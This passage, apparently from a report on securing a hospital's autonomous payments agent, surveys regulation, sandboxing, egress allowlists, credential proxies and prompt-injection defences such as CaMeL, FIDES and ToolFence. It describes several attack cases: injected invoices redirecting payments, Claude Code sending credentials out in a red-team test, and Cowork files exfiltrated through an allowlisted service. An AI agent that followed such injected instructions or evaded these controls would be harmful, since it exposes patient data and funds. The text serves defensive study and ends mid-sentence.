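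The FCA published its page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. According to The Paypers, firms must show that they understand an agent's autonomy, its risks and the controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities this might create. The hospital's bank could refuse such payments, so the hospital should ask the bank before building the agent.

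The FCA's guidance on AI agents rests on existing rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their area. A firm that breaks the existing rules could face fines, public censure or prosecution, and the FCA can ban individuals from regulated work. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that an earlier FCA publication identified poor practice at some firms, which added governance only after deployment or failed to update their monitoring as their systems changed.

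None of these documents specifies exactly which controls an engineer should install. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on more specific guidance, called overlays. Each overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases. A supplier therefore cannot truthfully claim that its agent complies with a finished NIST overlay for agents. The SP 800-53 catalogue is already available, and its controls on access and logging apply to agents as well as other software.

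### Low-risk tasks only, or controls in proportion?

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries are more cautious than the financial supervisors. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give it broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The hospital's agent conflicts with this advice because it handles patient data and makes payments. By contrast, the OCC lists an autonomous payment agent as an example of a critical use that may need stronger controls, and its framework does not prohibit one.

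The best argument for the agencies' position is that nobody can guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection. Relying on controls in proportion to the risk requires good evidence that they work, and much of the evidence comes from tests in which the attackers did not adapt to the controls. A company that grades its own risk also has an incentive to underrate it. Some losses are irreversible, such as the theft of a patient's diagnosis, which a hospital cannot make private again.

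The supervisors can reply that clerks make mistakes too, as the finance team did in Barracuda's simulation. The relevant question is whether an agent with good controls is riskier than the process it replaces, and a blanket rule applies whatever the answer. The FSB also warns that firms that avoid AI may become less able to detect cyber threats. Banks naturally prefer flexibility, and in its response to the FSB's draft, JPMorgan Chase supported a risk-based approach and listed controls including least-privilege access, traceable actions, circuit breakers that stop an agent and clear human accountability.

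The cybersecurity agencies and financial supervisors disagree less than they appear to. The agencies' advice isn't binding and doesn't define "low-risk" precisely. Most of their guidance covers how to secure agents that hold real privileges, which would be unnecessary if they expected organisations to use agents only for trivial work. The supervisors have not approved any particular agent. The two groups also have different roles, since the agencies mainly try to prevent attacks, while the supervisors already oversee firms whose business involves taking risks.

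The agencies' advice is the better starting point for the hospital. The hospital has fewer specialists than a large bank to test controls and monitor agents, and it can redesign the agent cheaply, for instance by having it prepare payments for a clerk to submit. If that works well, the hospital could later allow small unattended payments to verified accounts, with limits that the bank enforces. This would still allow more than the agencies advise if they consider every payment risky, but the hospital would know roughly how much it could lose.

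## Sandboxes, network limits and credential proxies

A hospital that gives its agent a terminal should assume that some of the commands the agent runs will come from an attacker. A sandbox limits what those commands can reach. It is usually used with an egress allowlist, which lists the destinations sandboxed programs may contact, and a credential proxy, which holds passwords and keys outside the sandbox.

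Conventional software enforces all these limits, so a persuasive email can't change them. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents are safer when a system's structure enforces its boundaries than when a prompt asks the model to respect them.

### From operating-system rules to virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs open files, start processes and use the network by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. A bug in the kernel can give an attacker control of the whole machine, so sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the real kernel a program can reach.

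**Operating-system restrictions** let a program use the real kernel but make the kernel refuse some requests. On Linux, Landlock limits the files a process can use, and seccomp limits the system calls it can make. Bubblewrap starts a program with its own restricted view of the machine's files, processes and network. Someone has to fit these rules to each program so that they protect the machine without stopping the program from working. The developers of gVisor, an alternative, warn that a program confined this way is "only one system call away from host compromise".

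A **container** gives a program its own files, process list and network connections, but shares the machine's kernel. How well it isolates the program depends on its settings. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a strict container with no network, read-only system files, an ordinary user account and a limit of 100 processes. A container does not protect the administrator's passwords if it includes the folder that holds them.

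**gVisor** puts a second kernel between the sandboxed program and the host kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles the sandboxed program's system calls without passing any straight through. It shares no code with the Linux kernel, so a bug in one is unlikely to exist in the other.

A **small virtual machine**, or microVM, behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, emulates very few devices, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon's cloud and several companies that rent out sandboxes for agents use Firecracker to run customers' code.

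| Isolation | What an attacker has to break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap | The shared kernel, or a gap in the rules | Almost no delay, but the rules need tailoring |
| Container | The shared kernel, or a careless setting | Little delay, but the company has to build and maintain an image |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel and then the real one | Almost none for calculation; about 2 times slower for simple system calls; up to 10–200 times slower when a program constantly opens and closes files |
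| Firecracker microVM | The program that runs the virtual machine, or the hardware separation | A start-up delay, plus memory for a separate kernel |

The gVisor slowdowns come from Anthropic's guide, which also says that Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts the start time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Either delay is long for a single short command, such as the Python program in *Sandlock* (2026) that runs for 50 milliseconds. *Sandlock* describes a lightweight sandbox whose target start time is under 10 milliseconds. But the hospital could start one virtual machine for a whole job, and the delay would hardly matter because the agent spends most of the job waiting for the model.

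The ranking from weakest to strongest is only approximate. gVisor's *Security Model* says that nobody should assume a system is safer just because it uses virtualisation, since the software around a virtual machine can have bugs too. *SideKernel* adds that how microVMs compare with Apple's Seatbelt, which enforces restrictions inside the macOS kernel, depends on the attack.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting configuration mistakes and software bugs. Even without escaping, a hijacked agent can send out patient records if its sandbox contains them and has internet access.

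### How coding agents are sandboxed

The makers of coding agents now use most of these methods. The table covers products from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Product | Isolation | Files that commands can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS | The working folder |
| Codex on a developer's machine | Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS | The workspace and temporary folders |
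| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | A container that OpenAI manages | Files inside the container |
| Code that Claude runs on claude.ai | A gVisor container | Temporary files that last for one session |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine | Folders that the user shares for writing |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced Claude Code's sandbox, which cut permission requests by 84% because commands inside the boundary could run without approval. OpenAI's Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux when Willison examined it in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now describes bubblewrap and seccomp.

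Claude Code's default sandbox settings suit a developer at a keyboard better than a hospital's unattended agent. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer by default, including common credential files. The hospital keeps its database password in a configuration file, so a malicious command could read the password under the default settings. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can change both defaults and can stop the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox.

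This sandbox also covers only commands, not Claude Code's file tools. Microsoft's researchers used one of those tools to obtain a key. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, which applies the same operating-system restrictions to every tool.

Codex starts with network access off. Turning it on gives commands unrestricted access to the internet unless the administrator also turns on the list of permitted sites, a separate setting that is off by default. Codex's cloud version makes credentials available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work. This works well for passwords that only the installation needs, but not for the hospital agent's mailbox token, which the agent needs all morning.

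Buyers of other products may find it harder to check such details. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes as an exception.

### One request through an egress allowlist

Suppose a thief's email leads the hospital's agent to run a command that uploads patients' names to the thief's website. The sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for it.

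1. The command tries to connect to the thief's site directly and fails.
2. It then asks the proxy to make the connection, and names the site.
3. The proxy looks for the name on the hospital's list, which contains the mail server, the bank, the records database and the model provider.
4. The name isn't there, so the proxy refuses the connection and logs the attempt.
5. The command ends with an error, and the names stay in the sandbox.

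Some products ask the user to approve each new site. The hospital's agent runs with nobody watching, so its proxy should refuse unknown sites automatically.

Most web traffic is encrypted, and Anthropic warns that its built-in proxy relies on the site name a program supplies, without inspecting the traffic. A malicious program may be able to name an approved site and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can catch this, but it then handles readable patient data, so the hospital must protect the proxy as carefully as the records database.

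A red-team exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why a company should not rely on the model to protect credentials. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a routine task, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences against injected text gave little help because the request came from the user. Either blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them would have stopped the theft.

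### Approved destinations

As EchoLeak showed, an allowlist fails if an attacker can collect data through an approved site. Outside researchers demonstrated a similar attack on Claude Cowork and reported it to Anthropic. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's service, since the product cannot work without it. In the user's folder, the researchers put a file containing hidden instructions and a key to an account they controlled. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

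Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because an entry permits everything a program can do at that address. As a fix, the company added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

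A hospital could test each entry by asking whether a stranger can receive data through that service. A stranger can do so through a code host such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account, through most chat services, and through the hospital's mail server unless it restricts recipients. Allowing only the hospital's own account on a service is safer than allowing the service's whole domain. OpenAI (2026) publishes part of the network policy for its staff's use of Codex. The policy blocks a well-known text-sharing site but allows every address under openai.com. The Cowork case suggests that a company should examine such broad entries even when it owns the domain.

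### One request through a credential proxy

A credential proxy moves the hospital's mailbox token to a separate process or machine, out of reach of terminal commands. *Tracekit Box*, which gives each job its own Firecracker machine, works roughly like this. Suppose the agent wants its unread mail:

1. Software in the sandbox prepares a request to the mail server, with a meaningless placeholder where the token should go.
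2. The request reaches the credential proxy outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy checks that the destination is exactly the hospital's mail server.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token, in the one part of the request where the server expects it, and sends the request.
5. The server returns the emails. The proxy removes any copy of the token from the response and passes the emails to the agent.

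The last step matters because some services repeat parts of a request in their replies. An attacker who controls the sandbox can use the mailbox while the proxy permits it, but cannot copy the token and use it later from another computer.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still relies on ad hoc ways of handling secrets. A fixed key is especially risky because anyone who has it can use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a service receiving such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one.

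*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls, and ranks three ways to stop the agent from bypassing it. The weakest is a program that looks for conflicting tools in the agent's settings. A network whose only exit is the gateway is stronger, and a credential proxy is the strongest because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials. This ranking makes sense for credentials but not for patient data. If patient names are already in the sandbox and the network is open, a command can send them out without a password. The hospital therefore needs both the restricted network and the proxy.

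The sandbox may still need a credential of its own. In OpenAI's service for running agents, the software inside the sandbox uses a key to connect to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* says that code written by the agent can read this key. OpenAI limits the damage by making the key work only for connecting. Keys that expire quickly also limit the damage.

Another approach would make the key impossible to copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents something like passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret key kept inside a device. The agent's key would stay in hardware, work with only one service and come with limits that a person has signed. This is a design for a future standard, so a hospital would need its bank and other services to adopt it.

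### Permitted requests from a hijacked agent

Moving the password to a credential proxy does not solve the confused deputy problem, because the proxy has no information about why the agent made a request. If a thief's invoice causes the agent to pay £4,180 to the wrong account, a proxy that checks only the destination will still add the real login, because the request goes to the hospital's bank. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the OAuth 2.1 access standard has the same weakness, because it checks only that a token is valid and covers the action.

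The proxy is still a good place for stricter rules. If every request to the bank has to pass through the proxy to get the login, it can check payees and amounts even when a terminal command sends the request. It would need to read the request's contents, and Anthropic describes two ways to do this: the proxy can decrypt traffic, or the agent can call a purpose-built tool outside the sandbox that makes the authenticated request itself. The second is simpler for a hospital with a few fixed tasks, because "pay invoice 7312" is easier to check than arbitrary web traffic.

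Jing and colleagues help explain why a sandbox leaves so much to other controls. They classify each attack by where isolation first fails, using five boundaries that separate the agent from its users, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the outside environment. In the false invoice example, isolation fails when the agent treats text from its email tool as authority to change a bank account. A sandbox acts later, when a command runs, so it can only limit the consequences.

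### Keeping patient data out of the sandbox

Commands run in a sandbox cannot expose records that the sandbox does not contain. One option is to give the sandbox **synthetic data**, made-up records with the same structure as real ones. A coding agent could write and test the hospital's reconciliation script using invented patients and operations. A person would then review the script before running it on real records, since a hijacked agent could have written a malicious one. Anthropic also advises companies to try unvetted connectors on fake data first. Synthetic records are useful for development and testing but not for the daily work, because they can't show whether the hospital used the implant on a bill.

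**De-identified data** comes from real patients, with the identifying details removed. HIPAA's simpler method requires removing exact dates and device serial numbers, which the script would use to match an implant invoice with an operation. The hospital could replace patients' names with codes, but the result might still legally count as patient data. It is probably better to run the script outside the agent's sandbox and return only "match" or "no match".

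**Each call to an outside model discloses data to its provider.** Anthropic states that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model provider whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox. In the hospital's morning routine, the script prints patients' names before the model writes the payment call, the notice to the manufacturer and the final report, so the provider would receive the names three times. The disclosure can be lawful under a suitable contract, but an egress allowlist cannot prevent it because the provider has to be on the list.

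The hospital could avoid the disclosure by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. It would have to check that model's resistance to prompt injection, and might give up a commercial model with better defenses. Returning only "match" is cheaper and works with either kind of model.

### Short-lived environments and reliable logs

Attackers can leave instruction files, scheduled jobs and login keys on a machine. Destroying the sandbox after each task removes them. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* describes this pattern with a new container for each task, and *Tracekit Box* does the same with virtual machines.

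The hospital could create a new sandbox, with a fresh context, for each invoice instead of each morning. Text in one supplier's email would then have no direct way to influence the next supplier's payment. This would not prevent or reverse changes outside the sandbox, such as a completed payment or a new account number in the supplier file. If the agent keeps its memory or a shared folder between tasks, malicious text stored there will carry over to the next sandbox.

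Destroying the sandbox can also destroy evidence, so logs have to be copied out of it while the agent works. Isolation makes this more important because it can also block security software. Anthropic reports that Cowork's virtual machine did this, and that business customers asked why their software could not monitor activity inside it. Administrators can export Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

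The hospital should store the log outside the sandbox to help prevent an attacker who takes over the agent from editing it. Logging systems also commonly include in each record a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing or deleting an old record creates a mismatch. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change, so the hospital should regularly send a copy of the latest fingerprint to a system that other people control.

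Deleting old patient data from the log would also break the chain. One solution, called crypto-erasure, is to encrypt each record's contents and later destroy the key, which makes the contents unreadable but keeps the chain intact. *aiAuthZ* tests this method and whether its chain detects edits and deletions, and reports that all the tests pass.

Even a log that nobody can alter may not reveal an attack. Anthropic warns that if malicious text steers an agent into sending out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

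### *Caging the Agents*

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. They ran on OpenClaw, the software from the LivePI tests, and had tools such as a shell and messaging. Maiti designed four layers of protection:

1. **Isolation.** Each agent runs in a gVisor container.
2. **Credential proxy.** A neighbouring container holds the keys and adds them to requests. It also limits the rate, size and destination of requests.
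3. **Egress allowlist.** Each type of agent can reach only a short list of services.
4. **Prompt integrity.** Trusted software records who sent each message and labels outside content as untrusted.

Maiti calls the fourth layer the most brittle, because it depends on the model following instructions about what to trust.

The most useful evidence concerns how the company stored its credentials. An audit on 11 March 2026 found four high-severity problems on three of the nine machines:

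- One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for the model service.
- On the same machine, any user could read the file that held all the agent's stored credentials.
- A second machine had the same fault.
- On a third, a start-up file contained a key for the model service.

The company fixed all four that day by removing the keys from the start-up files and tightening the permissions on the others. Some less serious problems remained, including a file with tokens in an agent's workspace. The new permissions keep other users of the machine out, but the agent presumably still needed to read its own credentials. A malicious email could therefore have made it reveal them, which the credential proxy should prevent.

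The auditor was itself an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines. Maiti recognises that this made it the most valuable target in the fleet and suggests that future designs consider ordinary scanning software instead. That seems wise, since looking for keys in known files and checking permissions doesn't require a language model.

Maiti reports that gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a call to the model takes 500 to 3,000, so the added delay is at most 1%. Reading files in sequence takes roughly 20% to 40% longer. Anthropic's guide gives a much larger slowdown, 10 to 200 times, for programs that constantly open and close files. gVisor should therefore have little effect on the speed of an accounts-payable agent, but it might noticeably slow a coding agent that builds large programs.

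The paper has serious limits as evidence that the design works. Its abstract says the company developed and deployed the architecture, but a later section calls the four-layer system the "current migration target". The newest version in use, from 9 March, had a firewall, logs of outgoing traffic, filtering of site names and written rules for the model. It still kept credentials in files and lacked gVisor and per-agent allowlists. The paper also claims results from 90 days, but its dated steps cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March.

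Maiti argued on paper which layer would address each of the 11 case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, but nobody tested the finished system by attacking it. Maiti claims coverage of all 11 in the abstract and direct protection against nine in the main text, but the paper's table supports only eight. Of the other three, one has only partial protection, one is outside the design's scope and one describes helpful behaviour that needs no defence.

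Some of the eight are also doubtful. Maiti credits the allowlist and the untrusted labels with addressing the case in which an agent disclosed 124 email records. But the agent gave those records to the person it was talking to, and an allowlist that permits the service people use to talk to the agent would let such a reply through.

The proposed allowlists include GitHub, Slack and Telegram, all of which can carry data to people outside the company. The list for the auditing agent also includes the cloud provider's metadata service, which can issue access tokens to programs on a machine. Unless the company restricts those tokens, the agent could obtain a credential without using the proxy.

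Moving to the new system could also change who receives patient data. The fleet reached Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, but under the proposed allowlists, requests would go directly to Anthropic. A hospital that made this change would need to check that its contracts covered the new supplier.

*Caging the Agents* gives good evidence that a healthcare company can leave powerful credentials exposed, and it offers a sensible plan for removing them. It does not measure how many attacks the plan would stop.

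### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it. A cloud provider's administrator, or an attacker who has taken over the provider's software, might then read it from memory. Confidential computing protects data during processing with a trusted execution environment, an area in which the processor keeps memory encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine. Through remote attestation, the hardware can issue a signed report of the software running there, so a hospital can check that software before sending records.

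Amanna and Shinde (2025), in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare*, propose using attestation for hospitals' AI systems. Both work for Google Cloud, and their design runs on its products. They argue that attestation lets a hospital verify compliance technically. It can verify part of compliance, such as which software handled a record, but it cannot show that the agent had a good reason to look the record up.

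Confidential computing by itself does little against prompt injection. In one of the paper's examples, a malicious note in a patient's record makes a model suggest a false diagnosis. The note would enter the protected environment as ordinary data, and the model would still read it. Confidential computing is still useful for protecting the hospital from its cloud provider.

### Airlock

Airlock, a research design from November 2026, uses confidential computing to protect the controls from the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, assume that an attacker may have hijacked the agent through untrusted text and then taken over the whole virtual machine it runs in.

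A supervisor, the software that enforces an agent's limits, is at risk if it shares a virtual machine with the agent. Maiti's proposed credential proxy raises a similar concern, since it runs in a container beside the agent's. Airlock instead runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor, which holds the real credentials, in another. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network of its own, so every file request and connection has to go through the supervisor's machine.

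A request to the hospital's bank would work like this:

1. The agent sends the request with a fake credential.
2. The supervisor checks the destination against the hospital's policy.
3. It writes a record of the connection to a ledger outside the machine, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
4. Once the ledger confirms the entry, the supervisor opens the connection and replaces the fake credential with the real one.

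The earlier entries survive even if an attacker later takes over the supervisor too. The last few seconds of some other activity, such as file access, may be missing because those requests do not wait for the ledger.

The team ran 12 agent tasks six times each. The average task took 85.7 seconds with both parts in one confidential virtual machine and 91.4 seconds with Airlock, about 7% longer. Work on the machine itself took 33% longer, but most of the total time was spent waiting for the model. The ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, another 4%, mainly because each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for its record. A hospital that processes invoices each morning could easily accept these delays.

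Airlock is not available to buy today. It depends on a security feature of Arm processors that no commercial chip offered when the team wrote the paper. They measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the feature in software, so the times are approximate. They base their security claims on analysis of the design, as Maiti does, and did not test Airlock against attacks.

The guarantees also explicitly exclude misuse of authorised services. If the hospital's policy lets the agent make payments at the bank, a thief's invoice could still cost the hospital £4,180. Airlock would attach the real login to the request and keep a reliable record of the connection.

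## Separating untrusted text from the power to act

A sandbox won't stop the hospital's agent from paying a thief through the hospital's own bank. To catch this payment, the system has to record that the account number came from a stranger.

Researchers have proposed several designs that separate untrusted text from the power to act. They assume that an attacker will sometimes fool a model, and they rely mainly on ordinary software to limit what happens next.

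### Labels for trust and secrecy

**Information-flow control** attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go and what it may influence. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents with two kinds of label. A trust label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a secrecy label records who may read it. Anything made from labelled data takes a combined label:

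label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), for any z made from x and y.

The symbol ⊔ means that the result carries the restrictions of both inputs. The result is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it.

Suppose the agent writes a message using a surgical record and an email from the implant manufacturer. The finance team may read both sources, but the manufacturer may read only the email. The message is untrusted because it draws on the email, and the manufacturer may not read it because it also draws on the surgical record.

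Software checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may do something consequential, such as make a payment, only if everything behind that decision is trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second rule would stop the message from reaching the manufacturer. This would limit what an attacker could learn, although the attacker could still influence the agent.

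These rules are too strict for an ordinary agent. Anything in the context might affect the next action, so a single email makes the whole context untrusted and the agent can't pay anyone afterwards. LivePI's tool-call defence could likewise label a whole session untrusted. When Costa and colleagues added the rules to an ordinary agent, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. An agent can complete more tasks if outside text is kept out of the context in which it chooses its actions.

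### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model has the tools but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. At the hospital it might work like this:

1. The finance team asks the privileged model to pay the latest invoice.
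2. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name EMAIL and gives the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for the amount and account number in EMAIL. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answers as AMOUNT and ACCOUNT.
4. The privileged model writes a call to pay AMOUNT to ACCOUNT.
5. The controller fills in the real values and submits the payment.

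The privileged model can't follow an instruction in the email because the instruction never reaches it. It may receive an answer from the quarantined model only if software can verify that answer, for instance by checking that it is one of a few fixed categories. This protection assumes that the user's request is honest and that no programming mistake lets other text through. Willison worried about such mistakes and called his own solution "pretty bad" because it would be complex to build and awkward to use.

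Another, more basic flaw in the pattern is that the thief can still choose the account number in step 3, either by fooling the quarantined model or just by writing a false invoice. The plan then runs exactly as the privileged model wrote it and pays the thief.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Google DeepMind identified that flaw in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies.

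The hospital's policy might require payment account numbers to come from the supplier file. Because ACCOUNT is labeled as coming from an email, the interpreter would either block the payment or refer it to a person. If the labels and policies are right, no wording in the email can change this outcome.

CaMeL has a privacy benefit too. The quarantined model's task is easier than the privileged model's, so a small model on the hospital's own machines might be good enough. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never receive the emails or the patients' names.

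The design needs a lot of preparation. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that someone also has to describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any results. Describing the formats is a modest one-time job for a fixed set of tools like the hospital's.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a much larger drop in completed tasks when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With CaMeL's policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 67% to 71% with the policies off.

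CaMeL also depends on its software never losing a label. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it with planted false data instead of commands. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% with two models but no label tracking. CaMeL's normal tracking reduced the rate only to 23.1%, because the software dropped the untrusted label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value. A stricter version, which also tracked decisions based on untrusted data, stopped every attack. Garby and colleagues found a similar gap, in which an untrusted value became trusted when it was inserted into a longer text. Programmers can fix such mistakes, but a hospital buying such a product should ask who has looked for them.

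### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible than CaMeL because its planning model works step by step and receives some results along the way. FIDES hides a result only if showing it would make the context more restricted. For example, the model can read a date that the mail system generated, but it receives only a placeholder for the body of the email.

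When the planning model's next step depends on hidden text, it can either open the text or have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email contains an invoice. Opening the text makes the context untrusted and blocks most consequential actions from then on. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, an attacker can force the wrong answer but can't send the planning model an instruction. The company can then choose to let the agent act on that answer. Willison describes a related pattern in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant.

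Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with one standard type of attack and OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules off and none with its rules on. The rules cost it some usefulness:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
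|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, which completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The zero is less impressive than it looks. The team labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but the hospital would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The team also left the restricted answers out of the test, so the results don't show how well those answers work. FIDES controls only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent uses might still infer something from its choices.

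The loss of usefulness also depends partly on what FIDES is compared with. A cautious company wouldn't let an ordinary agent make payments without asking someone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent finished without any human approval. By this measure, labels made the agent more useful. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks, FIDES finished 50.1%, and a new version of FIDES whose planning model knew the rules in advance finished 59.1%.

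### ToolFence: permissions for a single task

Another approach lets the agent read outside text and checks each action against permissions derived from the user's request. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a system of this kind. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay £4,180 to the implant manufacturer:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a separate model turns the request into a permission to use the payment tool once, for that payee and that amount.
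2. The agent reads its email and proposes a payment.
3. Ordinary software compares the payee, the amount and the number of uses with the permission. It rejects the thief's account, and would also reject a second payment to the manufacturer.
4. If the agent needs an action that no permission covers, another model reviews the proposal and may grant a new permission.

A permission can also specify where a value must come from instead of the value itself. This matters to the hospital because its morning request to process new invoices doesn't specify a payee. The thief can still choose the account if the permission takes the account number from the invoice, but not if it takes the number from the supplier file.

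Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with CaMeL using Alibaba's Qwen3-max:

| Measure | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| Attack success rate on AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate for attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| Attack success rate for malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
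| Running time, relative to no defence | 1 | 12.95 | 1.63 |

The team built ToolFence and may have tuned it better than CaMeL, but the difference in usefulness is large. In a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B, switching off ToolFence's checks on values such as the payee raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Switching off the reviewing model barely changed that rate, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

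The reviewing model also makes ToolFence's guarantee weaker than CaMeL's, because an attacker may be able to fool the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can grant overly broad permissions when an attacker spreads instructions across several records, which helps explain the 29.4%. ToolFence also trusts the user's request completely. In one banking task, the request listed the attacker's account as the new landlord's, so the payment matched its permission. The same would happen at the hospital if a clerk copied an account number from the thief's email into a request.

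The 0% on AgentDojo came from six fixed styles of attack, which adaptive attackers could improve on. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that rewrites attacks knowing only whether each attempt succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injections, had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. They weakened four of the five defences, including PIGuard, that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that model. The exception was Progent, which, like ToolFence, restricts tool calls according to the user's request. This is encouraging for ToolFence, though the team didn't test it.

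### One agent reads and another acts

A company can get much of the benefit from a simpler change. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) split an email assistant into two agents. The reader agent sees the emails and can only store a summary. The actor agent sees that summary and can send email. In the full design, the summary is a structured form with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and any action items.

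The attacks came from a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao ran 22,899 different attacks from the contest against a single OpenClaw agent with GPT-5 mini, and 649 of them (2.83%) succeeded. They then tried those 649 against other set-ups:

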